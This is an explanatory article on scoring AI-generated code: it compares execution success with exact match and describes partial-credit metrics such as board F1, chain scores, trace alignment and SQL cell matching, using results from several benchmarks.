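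Varying the number of examples showed how much the required form matters. The researchers gave CodeLlama-34B between zero and ten examples and scored its programs on the 130 validation boards. With no examples, it scored 0.75 on both function tasks, presumably because the prompt didn't specify a form. With five examples, it scored 0.99 when the examples showed functions made of put commands, but only 0.41 when they showed functions with a loop.

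The model learned a more useful but more error-prone style from the loop examples. Someone looking only at ES would conclude that the examples made the model worse. If the user needs a reusable function, some of the programs that contributed to the 0.75 may not have been acceptable.

### What a partial score means

An ES of 0.56 looks like partial credit, as if the programs had placed 56% of the parts correctly. It means something else. Each board counts as 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and ES is the average of these verdicts. GPT-4 failed on 57 of 130 boards when it had to write a function with a loop from template instructions, so its score is

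ES = (130 − 57) / 130 = 73/130 ≈ 0.56

The same calculation reproduces 28 of the 30 published ES scores. The other two, both for CodeLlama, are off by no more than 0.03. Because there are only 130 boards, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's score of 0.56 is fairly wide, from about 0.48 to 0.64.

The 0.56 score does not reflect how close the 57 failures came to succeeding. The paper's error tables give some idea of this by classifying each failed program by its first problem or main fault. The table below groups these error types into three categories. A code error means Python could not run the program, for example because of wrong indentation or an unknown function name. All figures are for template instructions.

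| Task | Model | Failures | Code error | Broke a placement rule | Ran but left a wrong board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with a loop | CodeLlama | 62 | 0 | 29 | 33 |
| Function with a loop | GPT-4 | 57 | 0 | 42 | 15 |
| Function with a loop | Claude 3 | 17 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Regular board, complex objects | CodeLlama | 119 | 4 | 33 | 82 |
| Regular board, complex objects | GPT-4 | 91 | 0 | 17 | 74 |
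| Regular board, complex objects | Claude 3 | 117 | 92 | 16 | 9 |

On regular boards of complex objects, GPT-4 failed 91 times. In 17 cases the program broke a placement rule, and in the other 74 it ran to the end but built the wrong board. Of those 74 boards, 43 had parts in the wrong location, 25 had the wrong number of parts, five had a wrong type of part and one had a wrong colour. Wrong boards get no partial credit, so a program that put a single object in the wrong cell scores the same as one that put every object in the wrong cell. The published tables don't show how many programs of each kind there were.

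Claude 3's failures on the same boards have a different cause. Syntax errors account for 92 of the 117, and the paper links them to hallucination, which here includes adding text that isn't Python. Of the 38 programs without a syntax error, 13 (34%) rebuilt their board, compared with the published ES of 0.10. Those 38 boards may have been easier than the rest, so 34% isn't an estimate of how the model would have scored without syntax errors. Even so, the low ES is mostly due to invalid Python.

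### How instructions affect execution success

Execution success also depends on the instructions. On regular boards of simple objects, GPT-4's failures rose from 0 with template instructions to 90 with human-written ones, and 55 of the 90 were boards with wrong colours. On complex objects, colour errors rose from 1 to 53, although the total number of failures hardly changed.

One possible cause is the order in which people mention colours. The ready-made functions take a list of colours and assign them to the parts in a fixed order, and the template instructions give the colours in that order. Suppose a function takes the nut's colour first and then the screw's, but a person writes "a blue screw on a red nut". A model that lists the colours in the order they are mentioned will build a blue nut with a red screw at every position, so the board will score 0 even though all the parts are in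 the right place.

Instructions written by a model can themselves be wrong. In one example from the paper, the target is a horizontal bridge that rests on a vertical bridge and a washer. All three models wrote instructions that place the horizontal bridge before the washer that should support it. A program that follows these instructions breaks the rule about equally high stacks and stops.

This kind of error accounts for 88 of GPT-4's 101 failures with model-written instructions for simple boards, and for 82 of Claude 3's 100. Kranti and colleagues write that such errors would not occur if a model extracted the information from the instructions accurately, but that can't be true when the instructions give the steps in the wrong order. Code that followed those instructions exactly could still fail, so the low ES scores in these rows measure both the instructions and the code.

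### The 2025 follow-up

Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen's next study of the task, *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025), used execution success as its main score and did not report exact match or CodeBLEU for the programs. They fine-tuned (further trained) several open models on 2,240 boards with template instructions, then tested whether the models could follow instructions written by people.

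The ES of Llama 3.3 70B with human-written instructions rose from 0.11 to 0.78 on simple boards, but only from 0.07 to 0.15 on regular boards. A person who rebuilt the boards by hand from the same instructions scored 0.98 on simple boards and 0.76 on regular ones.

In a later revision of the paper, Kranti and colleagues trained for three passes through the data instead of one and changed other training settings. Llama's new scores are lower on simple boards and higher on regular ones.

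| Model or person | Simple boards | Regular boards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned (first version) | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned (revised version) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned (revised version) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Person | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The GPT-4o scores in the table come from the revised version. The first version lists GPT-4o at 0.17 and 0.31, but these are the 2024 study's figures for GPT-4. Neither version includes a model released after mid-2025, so the gap between people and current models may be much smaller or may have closed.

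Part of an improvement in ES can come from better formatting. The researchers stopped any attempt whose answer broke the required format and counted it as unsuccessful. Before fine-tuning, 72% of Llama's answers for regular boards broke the format, so its score of 0.07 there is a poor measure of how well it could arrange parts. None of its answers for simple boards broke the format before fine-tuning, so the large gain there must come from better programs rather than better formatting.

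The person scored 0.76 on regular boards, so about 31 of the 130 were wrong. A different person had written the instructions, and the two could not ask each other questions. Some of the errors may be slips, since rebuilding all 260 boards took about 30 hours, and others may come from ambiguous instructions. If ambiguity is a common cause, no model can reliably reach 1.00 on these boards.

Success also depended on the number of parts. On simple boards, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rebuilt every object with two parts, 90% of those with three, 74% of those with four and 29% of those with five. All-or-nothing scoring explains only some of this drop. If the model got each part right independently and with the same probability, 90% on three parts would imply about 97% per part and 84% on five. The larger objects must have been harder for other reasons too, and the researchers point to their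 more complicated spatial relations.

In one example from the revised paper, the instruction was to place two washers in the bottom left corner with a bridge on top. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a function with the right parts, colours and arrangement, but scored 0 because of one wrong value. It called the function with row 1 instead of row 7, so the whole object appeared near the top of the board.

Two Qwen models solved the same task, and the paper describes their code as an exact match for the reference. But the code as printed has `x+dx` where the reference has `x + dx`, so both correct programs would have scored 0 on exact match under the 2024 study's strict string comparison.

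After fine-tuning, most of the programs that still failed on regular boards did run. For five of the six models in the revised version, 72% to 84% of the failures produced a finished board with a wrong part, colour or position. As in the first study, the researchers did not measure how much of each board was correct.

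## Giving partial credit for partly correct results

A graded score for executed code measures how much of the result is right. For the board programs, the scorer can compare the parts on the finished board with those on the target. The score's designer must decide what counts as one correct piece and make sure that a useless program scores near 0.

### Precision, recall and F1 on a board

Describe each part by its row, column, level in the stack, shape and colour. The target of the earlier example then consists of `(4, 2, 0, 'nut', 'red')` and `(4, 2, 1, 'washer', 'yellow')`. A placed part matches if it agrees with a target part on all five values. Precision is the share of placed parts that match, and recall is the share of target parts that the program placed correctly. F1 combines the two:

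F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a program can't score high by placing one safe part or by covering the board with guesses.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if colour is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (colours swapped) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E (no washer) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

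Candidate D gets the lowest possible score if colour has to match and the highest if it doesn't. D's board is useless if the colours stand for different materials, but it contains no mistakes if the question is whether the model understands positions. Reporting F1 both with and without colour avoids having to choose, and the gap between the two figures shows how much of the loss comes from colour.

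Comparing parts by their level in the stack can give similar omissions different scores. A program that leaves out the nut instead of the washer puts the washer on level 0, where the target has a nut, so its F1 is 0. Candidate E also leaves out one part but scores 0.67. To treat the two omissions alike, the scorer can compare the two stacks from bottom to top and count the parts in their longest shared sequence. The washer on its own then counts as one match out of two.

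A nearly correct program can also get an F1 of 0 because it puts the object in the wrong position. When the fine-tuned Llama model built the right object in row 1 instead of row 7, every part was in the wrong place, so its F1 would have been 0. Moving the finished object to the position where most parts match and recomputing F1 would give 1, showing that only the position was wrong.

In Python, the basic score takes a few lines:

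```
from collections import Counter

def board_f1(made, target):
    made, target = Counter(made), Counter(target)
    hits = sum((made & target).values())
    if hits == 0:
        return float(made == target)
    return 2 * hits / (sum(made.values()) + sum(target.values()))
```

Programs that stop with an error need their own scoring rule. When a program breaks a placement rule halfway through, the board may already hold several correct parts. Grading that board helps locate the mistake, but it also gives credit to an unusable program. The scoring rule would have mattered in the board experiments, where many of the failed programs broke a placement rule.

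### The empty-program baseline

Counting correct cells is a poor way to grade a board when most cells are empty. The target in the example fills one cell of 64, so a program that does nothing gets the other 63 right and scores 98.4%. Candidates D and E also get 63 cells right, so they score the same as an empty program. Counting only placed parts solves the problem, since an empty program has a recall of 0.

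*Draw Me a Flower* (Lachmy, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2021) scored drawings this way. Its benchmark, HEXAGONS, comes from a game in which one person describes a picture on a board of 180 hexagonal tiles and another tries to redraw it. A blank board would match a picture of a seven-tile flower on 173 tiles, or 96.1%. The score therefore covers only coloured tiles, and a tile counts as correct if both its position and its colour match.

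They computed F1 in two ways. The board-based version compares all the coloured tiles after each instruction, while the action-based version compares only the tiles that changed colour in that step. In their worked example, the correct board has five coloured tiles, the predicted board has seven, and three are the same, so precision is 3/7, recall is 3/5 and the board-based F1 is 0.5. The latest instruction called for three changes. The prediction contained five, only one of them correct, so the action-based F1 is 0.25. The board-based score is higher because it includes tiles from earlier steps.

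People who redrew the pictures had an average F1 of 91.1% on whole boards and 84.5% on single steps. Exact match, which here requires every tile to be correct, was instead lower for boards (72.3%) than for steps (76.0%). Tiles left over from earlier steps probably explain both differences. Correct ones raise the board's F1, but a single wrong one makes every later board fail exact match until someone corrects it.

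*From Abstraction to Action* (Lisha and Tsarfaty, 2026) uses the same benchmark to compare three ways for a model to draw the whole picture: listing the tiles, writing ordinary Python, and writing Python with a library of 41 drawing functions that the researchers designed. When GPT-5.1 with little reasoning switched from listing tiles to ordinary Python, its average board improved slightly, with F1 rising from 0.683 to 0.708, but it produced no more perfect boards. Its exact match went from 0.236 to 0.231, or from 44 to 43 perfect boards out of 186 (62 test pictures, three runs each). With the library, F1 rose to 0.774 and exact match to 0.371.

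Code can also get a fairly high F1 despite a basic misunderstanding. Lisha and Tsarfaty had GPT-5.1 write its own drawing library, and one version treated the hexagonal board as a rectangular grid. Seven of its ten functions relied on that mistake and coloured the wrong tiles, though they ran without errors. The average F1 with this library was still 0.700.

### The share of tests passed

The simplest partial-credit score for a program with unit tests is the share of tests it passes. This share can rank programs that would tie at 0 on an all-or-nothing score because they failed at least one test, as nearly all the contest programs in APPS-Eval did.

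The share of tests passed depends heavily on which tests someone wrote. Suppose a faulty `incr_list` skips negative numbers, and eight of its ten tests use only positive numbers, so it passes 80%. If the tester adds 90 more lists of positive numbers, the same program passes 98%. Grouping the tests by requirement and averaging the group scores prevents this. The program then gets 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, which averages 0.5 however many tests each group contains.

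When tests have few possible answers, a function that always gives the same answer can score well, much as the empty program does on the board. If a function must tell whether a number is prime and the tests are the numbers from 1 to 100, always answering "no" passes 75 of them. The scorer can correct for a baseline score b by rescaling each score s to (s − b) / (1 − b), which gives 0 for the constant answer and 1 for a perfect function. But rescaling doesn't fix a poorly chosen unit. On the board, it would lower both the empty program and candidate E from 98.4% to 0, even though candidate E placed one of the two parts correctly.

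### Steps completed before the first failure

When each step depends on the one before, the scorer can count how far a program gets. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for web applications. A coding agent receives a working application whose source code it cannot see, and an editable copy with some features removed. It has to restore those features. For each one, the harness replays recorded browser actions on the repaired copy and checks for the expected results.

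The features form chains. In a copy of the planning tool Trello, for instance, a user has to create an account before making a board with cards, and has to make a card before opening it. Let V(k) be 1 if the recording runs without a failure from the start up to the k-th removed feature, and 0 otherwise. For r removed features,

binary score = V(r)

chain score = (V(1) + V(2) + … + V(r)) / r

Suppose an agent has to restore both card creation and the card editor. If card creation works but the editor doesn't, the binary score is 0 and the chain score is 1/2.

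The table gives the results for six of the nine models on the 250 tasks with at least two removed features. The last column gives the average chain score on failed tasks, calculated by dividing the gap between the two scores by the share of tasks that failed.

| Model | Binary score | Chain score | Average chain score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.2% | 88.2% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2% | 71.1% | 21% |
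| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.4% | 63.4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% | 53.0% | 21% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40.4% | 50.9% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.8% | 22.6% | 11% |

GPT-6 Astra gains the least from partial credit because it has the fewest failures, but its failed attempts came closest to passing. This may be partly due to which tasks it failed, since a failed attempt can earn at most 1/2 on a task with two features to restore, but up to 7/8 on a task with eight.

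Adding the 50 tasks with a single removed feature raises Astra's scores to 84.3% and 90.2%. Over all 300 tasks, Grok 4.6 leads Claude Sonnet 5 on the binary score (48.3% to 47.3%) but trails on the chain score (57.1% to 57.5%). Judging by the figures, Grok solved 44 of the 50 single-feature tasks and Sonnet solved 40, while Sonnet got further on the longer tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the drop on longer tasks, as with the larger objects in the board experiments. Claude Opus 5 restored a single feature in 96% of cases. If features were independent, it would complete about 72% of eight-feature tasks (0.96^8), but it completed only 32%. Kim and colleagues found that agents spent much less effort per feature on these tasks, with about 75% fewer looks at the working application.

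Chain scoring penalizes early mistakes much more than late ones. With eight features, a fault in the first gives 0 and a fault in the last gives 7/8, even if the other seven work in both cases. That is reasonable if a user can't get past the first fault, but the score is a poor measure of how much code needs repair. Credit for early steps can also have little practical value. When agents had to rebuild whole applications from almost nothing, Claude Opus 5 had a chain score of 29.6% on one Trello copy but completed none of the tested workflows.

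### Comparing execution traces

For some programs, the intermediate steps matter as much as the final state. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur et al., 2025) scores code that controls an X-ray instrument at a synchrotron, a research facility that produces very intense X-rays. It runs the reference and generated programs on a simulated instrument and records an execution trace of each, which is a timestamped list of every change to a motor position, temperature or other setting.

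An alignment algorithm then pairs up the two lists and finds the changes that match, are missing or are extra. The match rate is the share of changes with the right setting and value. A timing score measures whether the matched changes happened at the right pace, and a temperature score compares the two temperature curves. The full score is

0.8 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score

or, for tasks that involve temperature,

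0.6 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score + 0.2 × temperature score

A second measure, which the researchers call accuracy, is 1 if the program passes strict checks on every aspect and 0 otherwise. On 20 tasks with loops or conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a full score of 91% but an accuracy of 48%. About half of its programs failed at least one strict check, although most of their actions matched.

Experts also scored low on the strict measure. Two scientists who work with the instrument wrote programs for the same tasks and had accuracies of 55% and 40%, with full scores of 94% and 85%. Many of the instructions can be read in several ways. After a scan, for example, one person returns the sample to its starting position and another leaves it where it is. The researchers supplied several references for most tasks and used the best match, but fewer than five references can't cover every good answer.

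Two of the published examples show weaknesses in the full score. In one, the task was to move a sample and then align it. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote `sam.aligned()` instead of `sam.align()`, so the alignment never happened. Its match rate was 50% and its timing score was 1, for a full score of 0.6. A third of that score came from the timing of the half that worked. Multiplying the match rate by the timing score, instead of adding them, would have given 0.5.

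The second task was to measure a grid of 12 points. GPT-5 wrote a zigzag path, which saves motor movement and visits the same 12 points as the reference if the sample starts at the corner of the grid. Its full score was only 0.65 because the path visits the points in a different order. Athene-v2 confused absolute positions with relative movements and measured the wrong points, but still scored 0.53. Comparing traces step by step can thus reject a good alternative for the same reason as exact match does. If the order of measurements doesn't matter, computing F1 over the measured points would give the zigzag path a score of 1.

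### Partial credit for database queries

A database query returns a table, so the natural units for partial credit are the values in its cells. *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a graded score for questions about aircraft maintenance. It compares every column of the generated result with every column of the reference result. For each pair, precision is the share of generated values that occur anywhere in the reference column, and recall is the share of reference values that occur in the generated column. Each column's score is its best F1 across these comparisons. The average score of the generated columns is the overall precision, the average score of the reference columns is the overall recall, and the final score is the F1 of the two.

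If the reference query returns five rows and the generated query returns only the first four, with no repeated values, this score is 0.89, while execution accuracy is 0. Sutanto and colleagues argue that a chatbot could still write a useful answer from the four rows.

However, the score ignores which values belong together. Suppose a query should return the rows "nut, red" and "washer, yellow". A query that makes candidate D's mistake returns "nut, yellow" and "washer, red". Both columns contain the right values, so the score is a perfect 1. A query that returns each correct row several times also scores 1.

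Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *SQLMorph*, keep the rows together. Their scores are

precision = matched cells / cells in the generated result

recall = matched cells / cells in the reference result

with F1 computed from them as before. Matching takes place in stages:

1. The scorer pairs up the columns, either by exact name or by meaning. To match by meaning, it compares embeddings of each column's name and some of its values, and pairs columns whose embeddings are similar enough.
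2. It counts the rows that agree in every paired column. If the same row occurs three times in one result and twice in the other, it counts twice.
3. It can then pair the remaining rows by similarity and give credit for the individual cells that agree. This step is optional.
4. It either counts extra columns against precision or ignores them.

On the table with the swapped colours, this method gives 0 without the third step and 0.5 with it.

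Malekpour and colleagues tested the scores by introducing single errors into correct queries from BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark whose wrong references Jin and colleagues studied. All 15 kinds of error reduced execution accuracy to 0. The table shows the average graded scores for seven of them when columns are matched by exact name and partly matching rows get no credit.

| Error | Execution accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
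|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column missing | 0% | 100% | 57% | 72% |
| Too few rows (lower LIMIT) | 0% | 96% | 39% | 55% |
| DISTINCT removed | 0% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Too many rows (higher LIMIT) | 0% | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| All conditions on rows removed | 0% | 4% | 46% | 5% |
| Condition for joining tables removed | 0% | 2% | 58% | 2% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

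Low precision usually points to unwanted rows and low recall to missing data, so the two figures together help a developer find the fault. However, removing all the conditions, which should only add rows, lowered recall to 46%, probably because many of the queries return a single number, such as a count, and extra rows change that number.

Another error reveals a flaw in the precision figures. Reversing a condition on groups of rows gave a recall of 0 but an average precision of 36%. A recall of 0 means that no cells matched, so by the formula precision should also be 0. The software presumably gives an empty result a precision of 1, which makes recall and F1 safer to compare.

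### Ranking systems on their failures

Malekpour and colleagues then compared three text-to-SQL systems, CHESS, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, on 1,534 BIRD questions. All three failed on 410 questions (26.7%), so execution accuracy can't rank the systems on those. The researchers write that the order "remains unchanged" under the graded scores, with CHESS first, DIN-SQL second and MAC-SQL third, but their F1 results contradict this.

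| Columns matched by | Credit for part of a row? | CHESS | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | no | 18.44% | 18.42% | 14.63% |
| Exact name | yes | 18.82% | 18.51% | 14.84% |
| Meaning | no | 15.14% | 17.18% | 11.91% |
| Meaning | yes | 17.82% | 19.71% | 13.82% |

CHESS and DIN-SQL are practically tied when column names must match exactly, and DIN-SQL leads by about two points when columns are matched by meaning. According to the text, CHESS has higher recall, but DIN-SQL's recall is higher in all four settings.

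The paper doesn't explain the change, but the matching rules may be the cause. Matching by meaning pairs more columns, which can raise or lower a score. It raises the score when a query returns the right data under a different column name. In one published example, the reference returns the columns `School` and `Street`, while DIN-SQL returns `School Name`, `Street` and three others. With exact names, only `Street` can match, so recall can't exceed 0.5. Matching by meaning raises recall to 0.98.

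But an extra pair can also lower the score, because a row must agree in every paired column to earn credit. If a query returns the right school names next to the wrong addresses, pairing the address columns makes every row fail. Giving credit for part of a row removes most of this penalty. When columns are matched by meaning, partial credit adds 2.7 points for CHESS and 2.5 for DIN-SQL, compared with 0.4 and 0.1 when column names must match exactly.

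When partly correct rows earn credit, matching names by meaning instead of exactly raises DIN-SQL's score by 1.2 points and lowers CHESS's by 1.0. DIN-SQL may therefore have returned correct data under different names more often than CHESS. The paper gives only averages and one example, so confirming this would require the individual results.

CHESS would almost certainly stay ahead of DIN-SQL if the graded score covered the whole benchmark. It answered about 88 more of the 1,534 questions correctly, while DIN-SQL's two-point lead on these 410 failures equals only about eight correct answers.

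### The dispute over partial credit

A result can be close to correct by some measure and still be useless. Berti and colleagues make this objection to the token-based score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so it gets most of the credit, but its answer is off by 7,000.

The example is a strong argument against counting digits. An answer of 9725 also has one wrong digit, so it gets the same score even though it is off by only 1. A score based on the size of the error would separate the two answers. Similarly, Llama's program differs from a correct one by a single character, with row 1 instead of row 7, but an F1 over the placed parts correctly shows that none of them is in the right place. Scoring the result in units that matter to the user therefore answers part of the objection.

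Partial credit is misleading for some uses, because they have no room for partly correct results. A robot that leaves out a washer produces a faulty assembly every time, so an F1 score of 0.67 doesn't make it two-thirds as useful as one that includes it. A query that returns four rows out of five is harmless for some questions, but it gives the wrong answer if the user wants to know how many aircraft are waiting for repair.

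Researchers who propose graded scores mostly accept this limit. Malekpour and colleagues intend theirs for finding faults during development, when the correct result is available for comparison. Van der Vleuten and colleagues reserve their strict measure for highly sensitive systems and still want a person or a simulation to check code before it runs on the real instrument. A binary score suits deciding whether to accept a program, but a graded score is more useful for deciding what to fix or comparing models that nearly always fail.

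An average graded score should appear next to the share of perfect results. A model that builds half its boards perfectly and leaves the rest empty has an average F1 of 0.5. So does a model that gets every board half right, but only the first model produces usable boards.

### Checking a graded score

Before using a graded score, run it on a few programs whose quality is already known.

1. **The reference.** It must score exactly 1. So should a correct program written in another way, such as candidate C or the zigzag scan.
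2. **An empty program.** It should score 0. If it doesn't, count different units or rescale the score.
3. **A random program.** Place the right number of random parts in random cells, repeat this a few hundred times and take the average. Anything well above 0 is credit for luck.
4. **A program that returns everything.** A query without conditions finds every correct row, so only a penalty for unwanted rows can keep its score low.
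5. **Programs with one known error.** Include swapped colours, a missing part, a shifted object and duplicated rows. If a serious error costs less than a trivial one, change the units or their weights before scoring any model.

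## How far the two scores differ on other tasks, and when matching is the better test

On the board tasks, the exact-match score was either zero or close to the execution-based score. Most other tasks fall between these extremes. Dividing the exact-match score by the execution-based score gives the match share, an estimate of the fraction of correct programs that match the reference (the second factor in the earlier formula). The estimate assumes every matching program also passes the tests.

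### Translated programs

Lachaux and colleagues published both scores for TransCoder in all six directions between C++, Java and Python. Their references came from GeeksforGeeks, a website with solutions to the same coding problems in several languages. Yang and colleagues later corrected 252 errors in this collection and used it to test newer models, including GPT-3.5.

| Direction | TransCoder: matched | Passed tests | Match share | GPT-3.5: matched | Passed tests | Match share |
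|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 60.9% | 5% | 26.6% | 82.2% | 32% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 44.5% | 15% | 11.4% | 87.1% | 13% |
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 80.9% | 31% | 27.5% | 92.9% | 30% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 35.0% | 11% | 10.7% | 89.2% | 12% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 32.2% | 15% | 6.7% | 89.5% | 7% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 24.7% | 3% | 6.2% | 74.9% | 8% |

Only about one in 20 of TransCoder's correct translations from C++ to Java exactly matched the reference, compared with nearly one in three from Java to C++. These shares are approximate because some functions have no tests. Yang and colleagues' percentages imply that they counted matches over 568 functions but test results over only 464 to 482, depending on the target language.

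The match share varied much less between models than the pass rate did. Yang and colleagues also tested CodeGen and three sizes of LLaMA in four of the directions. From Python to C++, the pass rates of the five language models ranged from 16% to 90%, but their match shares were between 5% and 9%. From C++ to Python, the match shares were between 10% and 15%. They varied more from C++ to Java, where they ranged from 22% to 47%.

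Using such a share to convert a published exact-match score into an estimate of correctness is risky, as TransCoder's results show. When Yang and colleagues ran TransCoder on the corrected data, 14.4% of its C++ to Java translations matched and 49.8% passed the tests. Matches therefore equaled 29% of passes, compared with 5% in the original test, for what should be the same model. Neither paper explains the difference. TransCoder's average BLEU in the original test was 85.4 out of 100, so most of its translations were close to the references. A small, repeated difference in style, or a stricter comparison rule, could have kept them from matching.

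Exact match can also barely change when the code improves. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repair translations that failed automatically generated tests. The repairs raised its average pass rate over the six translation directions from 87.65% to 89.31%, while exact match rose from 16.40% to 16.43%. A repair usually changes only the faulty lines, so a program that takes a different approach from the reference still doesn't match it once fixed.

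### Completions, queries and configuration files

The two scores are closer when a model has to write only a short piece of code. *Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on filling a gap in a source file, given the code before and after it. The missing piece averaged about 16 tokens. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reproduced the original exactly in 54.1% of cases and passed in 84.5%, for a match share of 64%. The share was between 50% and 66% for all 11 models, even though their pass rates ranged from 19% to 85%.

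A completion passes this benchmark if the finished file compiles and runs without errors. Some passing completions may therefore do the wrong thing, and if so, the true match share is higher than these figures.

Some mismatches in this task are real faults. StarCoder2 often wrote past the end of the gap. Exact match rejects any such answer, as most programmers would, and the extra code can stop the file from running. StarCoder2-7B matched in only 9.7% of cases and passed in 19.3%, even after the researchers cut its answers to the number of lines in the original.

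Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, found a similar match share for queries in Joern, a tool for analyzing source code. A query can, for instance, list the public methods of a class or trace how a user's input reaches a database. When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the queries itself, 26.7% matched the reference and 43.3% returned the same result, for a match share of 62%.

The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and the model attempted each one three times. The percentages correspond to 16 and 26 of 60 attempts, so the gap is ten attempts and could come from as few as four tasks. Each query also ran on only one project, where a wrong query can return the right result by chance.

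Narasimhan also tried having the model only fill in a form, with fields such as the type of query and the name of a method. An ordinary program then turns the form into a query, always in the same way. The share of correct results rose to 58.3%, and Narasimhan reports that the gap between the two scores shrank but does not give the new exact-match figure. One would expect a smaller gap when the model no longer chooses the wording. The gap may also have shrunk partly because the same person probably wrote the program and the reference queries.

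Configuration files leave more room for variation. *CloudEval-YAML* (2024) tests models on writing files that specify which programs cloud software such as Kubernetes should run and how to connect them. The reference files average 28 lines. The tests apply each generated file to a small virtual cluster. GPT-4 passed the tests on 51.5% of problems but matched the reference on only 9.2%, a match share of 18%.

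The order of named settings in such a file usually has no effect. When the scorer loaded both files and compared the settings regardless of order, GPT-4's exact match rose from 9.2% to 19.8% and its match share from 18% to 38%. Other harmless differences still count as mismatches, such as a choice between two versions of the Ubuntu operating system. The models date from 2023, so these pass rates are weak evidence about current models.

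### What predicts the gap

If the gap between the two scores depends on how many wordings are acceptable, the match share should fall as a task gives the model more freedom. The table lists the results in order and includes two board tasks for comparison.

| Task | Model | Exact match | Execution-based score | Match share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put commands for a board | GPT-4 | 97–100% | 100% | at least 97% |
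| Filling a short gap | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.1% | 84.5% | 64% |
| Code-analysis query | Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.7% | 43.3% | 62% |
| Java to C++ | GPT-3.5 | 27.5% | 92.9% | 30% |
| Cloud configuration | GPT-4 | 9.2% | 51.5% | 18% |
| Python to C++ | GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 89.5% | 7% |
| Board function made of put commands | GPT-4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The order in the table broadly fits the explanation, but the studies differ in their models, comparison rules and tests, so the table is weak evidence on its own. Comparisons within a single study are more convincing. In *CloudEval-YAML*, for example, the share of outputs counted as matches doubled for the same model outputs when the scorer ignored the order of settings.

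The translation results are an even better test because translations into C++ have the same reference programs, and so the same reference length and style, whether the source is in Java or Python. Yet GPT-3.5's match share was 30% from Java and 7% from Python. For translations into Java, it was 32% from C++ and 8% from Python.

Java and C++ have similar syntax, so a translator can often follow the source line by line and match the reference. Python functions usually don't state the types of their inputs, so the translator has to choose them, and more than one choice can pass the tests. The gap between the two scores therefore depends on how much the prompt determines the wording of the answer, as well as on the answer's length.

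The bottom row of the table is an exception, probably because one formatting difference affected every program. A large gap can come from either many acceptable wordings or one difference that recurs across programs.

### When outputs also have several wordings

Shell commands, which people type to control a computer, pose a further problem because two correct commands can print different text. For the request "Print the disk usage of the current directory", `du -s .` prints a plain number and `du -d 0 -h` prints the same size with a unit. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) measured how well different methods recognise such pairs. They collected 300 requests with two correct commands each, and made 300 wrong pairs by combining commands from different requests.

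| Method | Correct pairs recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU of at least 0.75 | 39% | 69% |
| GPT-4 reads both commands | 51% | 76% |
| Run both and compare the words in their output | 65% | 82% |
| Run both and let GPT-4 compare the outputs | 91% | 95% |

Running the commands helped, but a text comparison of their outputs still missed about a third of the correct pairs. The best method combined execution with a judge that was given the user's request.

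The methods would probably be less accurate in real use than these figures suggest. Most of the wrong pairs in the test combine commands for unrelated jobs, which are easy to tell apart. A model's mistakes are more likely to resemble the right command, with one wrong option or folder name, and the test gives little idea of how often each method would accept such mistakes.

### Matching compiled code

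Decompilation is the main case in which an exact match is better evidence than passed tests. A decompiler tries to recover source code from a compiled program, for example to find out what a piece of malware does. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proposes source code together with compiler settings. The system compiles each proposal and compares the resulting assembly, a readable form of machine instructions, with the original program's assembly. It then uses any differences to revise the proposal.

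Before comparing, Echo replaces memory addresses with standard labels, because addresses can change without affecting what the code does. It keeps the instructions, constants, branches and the identity of each called function. Compilation also removes many differences in how the source code is written.

In decompilation, the original machine code defines what the recovered program must do. If a recovered function compiles to the same instructions, it behaves like the original on every input, not just the tested ones, provided the functions and data it refers to are also the same. Real compiled programs usually come without tests. Malware may also cause damage when it runs, or change its behaviour if it detects that someone is studying it.

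Bi and colleagues tried the system on Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices such as cameras. The system exactly matched 22 of 62 functions. GPT-5.6 Luna matched five with one attempt per function and eight with up to 20.

A match doesn't prove that the recovered source is the original, because different source code can compile to the same instructions. Echo found its matches on Mirai even though the original compiler settings weren't among its options.

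A mismatch also does not prove that the recovered code is wrong. In some of the Mirai functions, the compiler had only kept a value in a different register (a small store inside the processor) or reserved 2,080 bytes of working memory instead of 2,088. Neither difference has to change what the function does. But a small difference can also be a serious error. In another example, the two versions differed only in a few constants, but the recovered function checked for multiples of 3 and 5 instead of 11 and 13.

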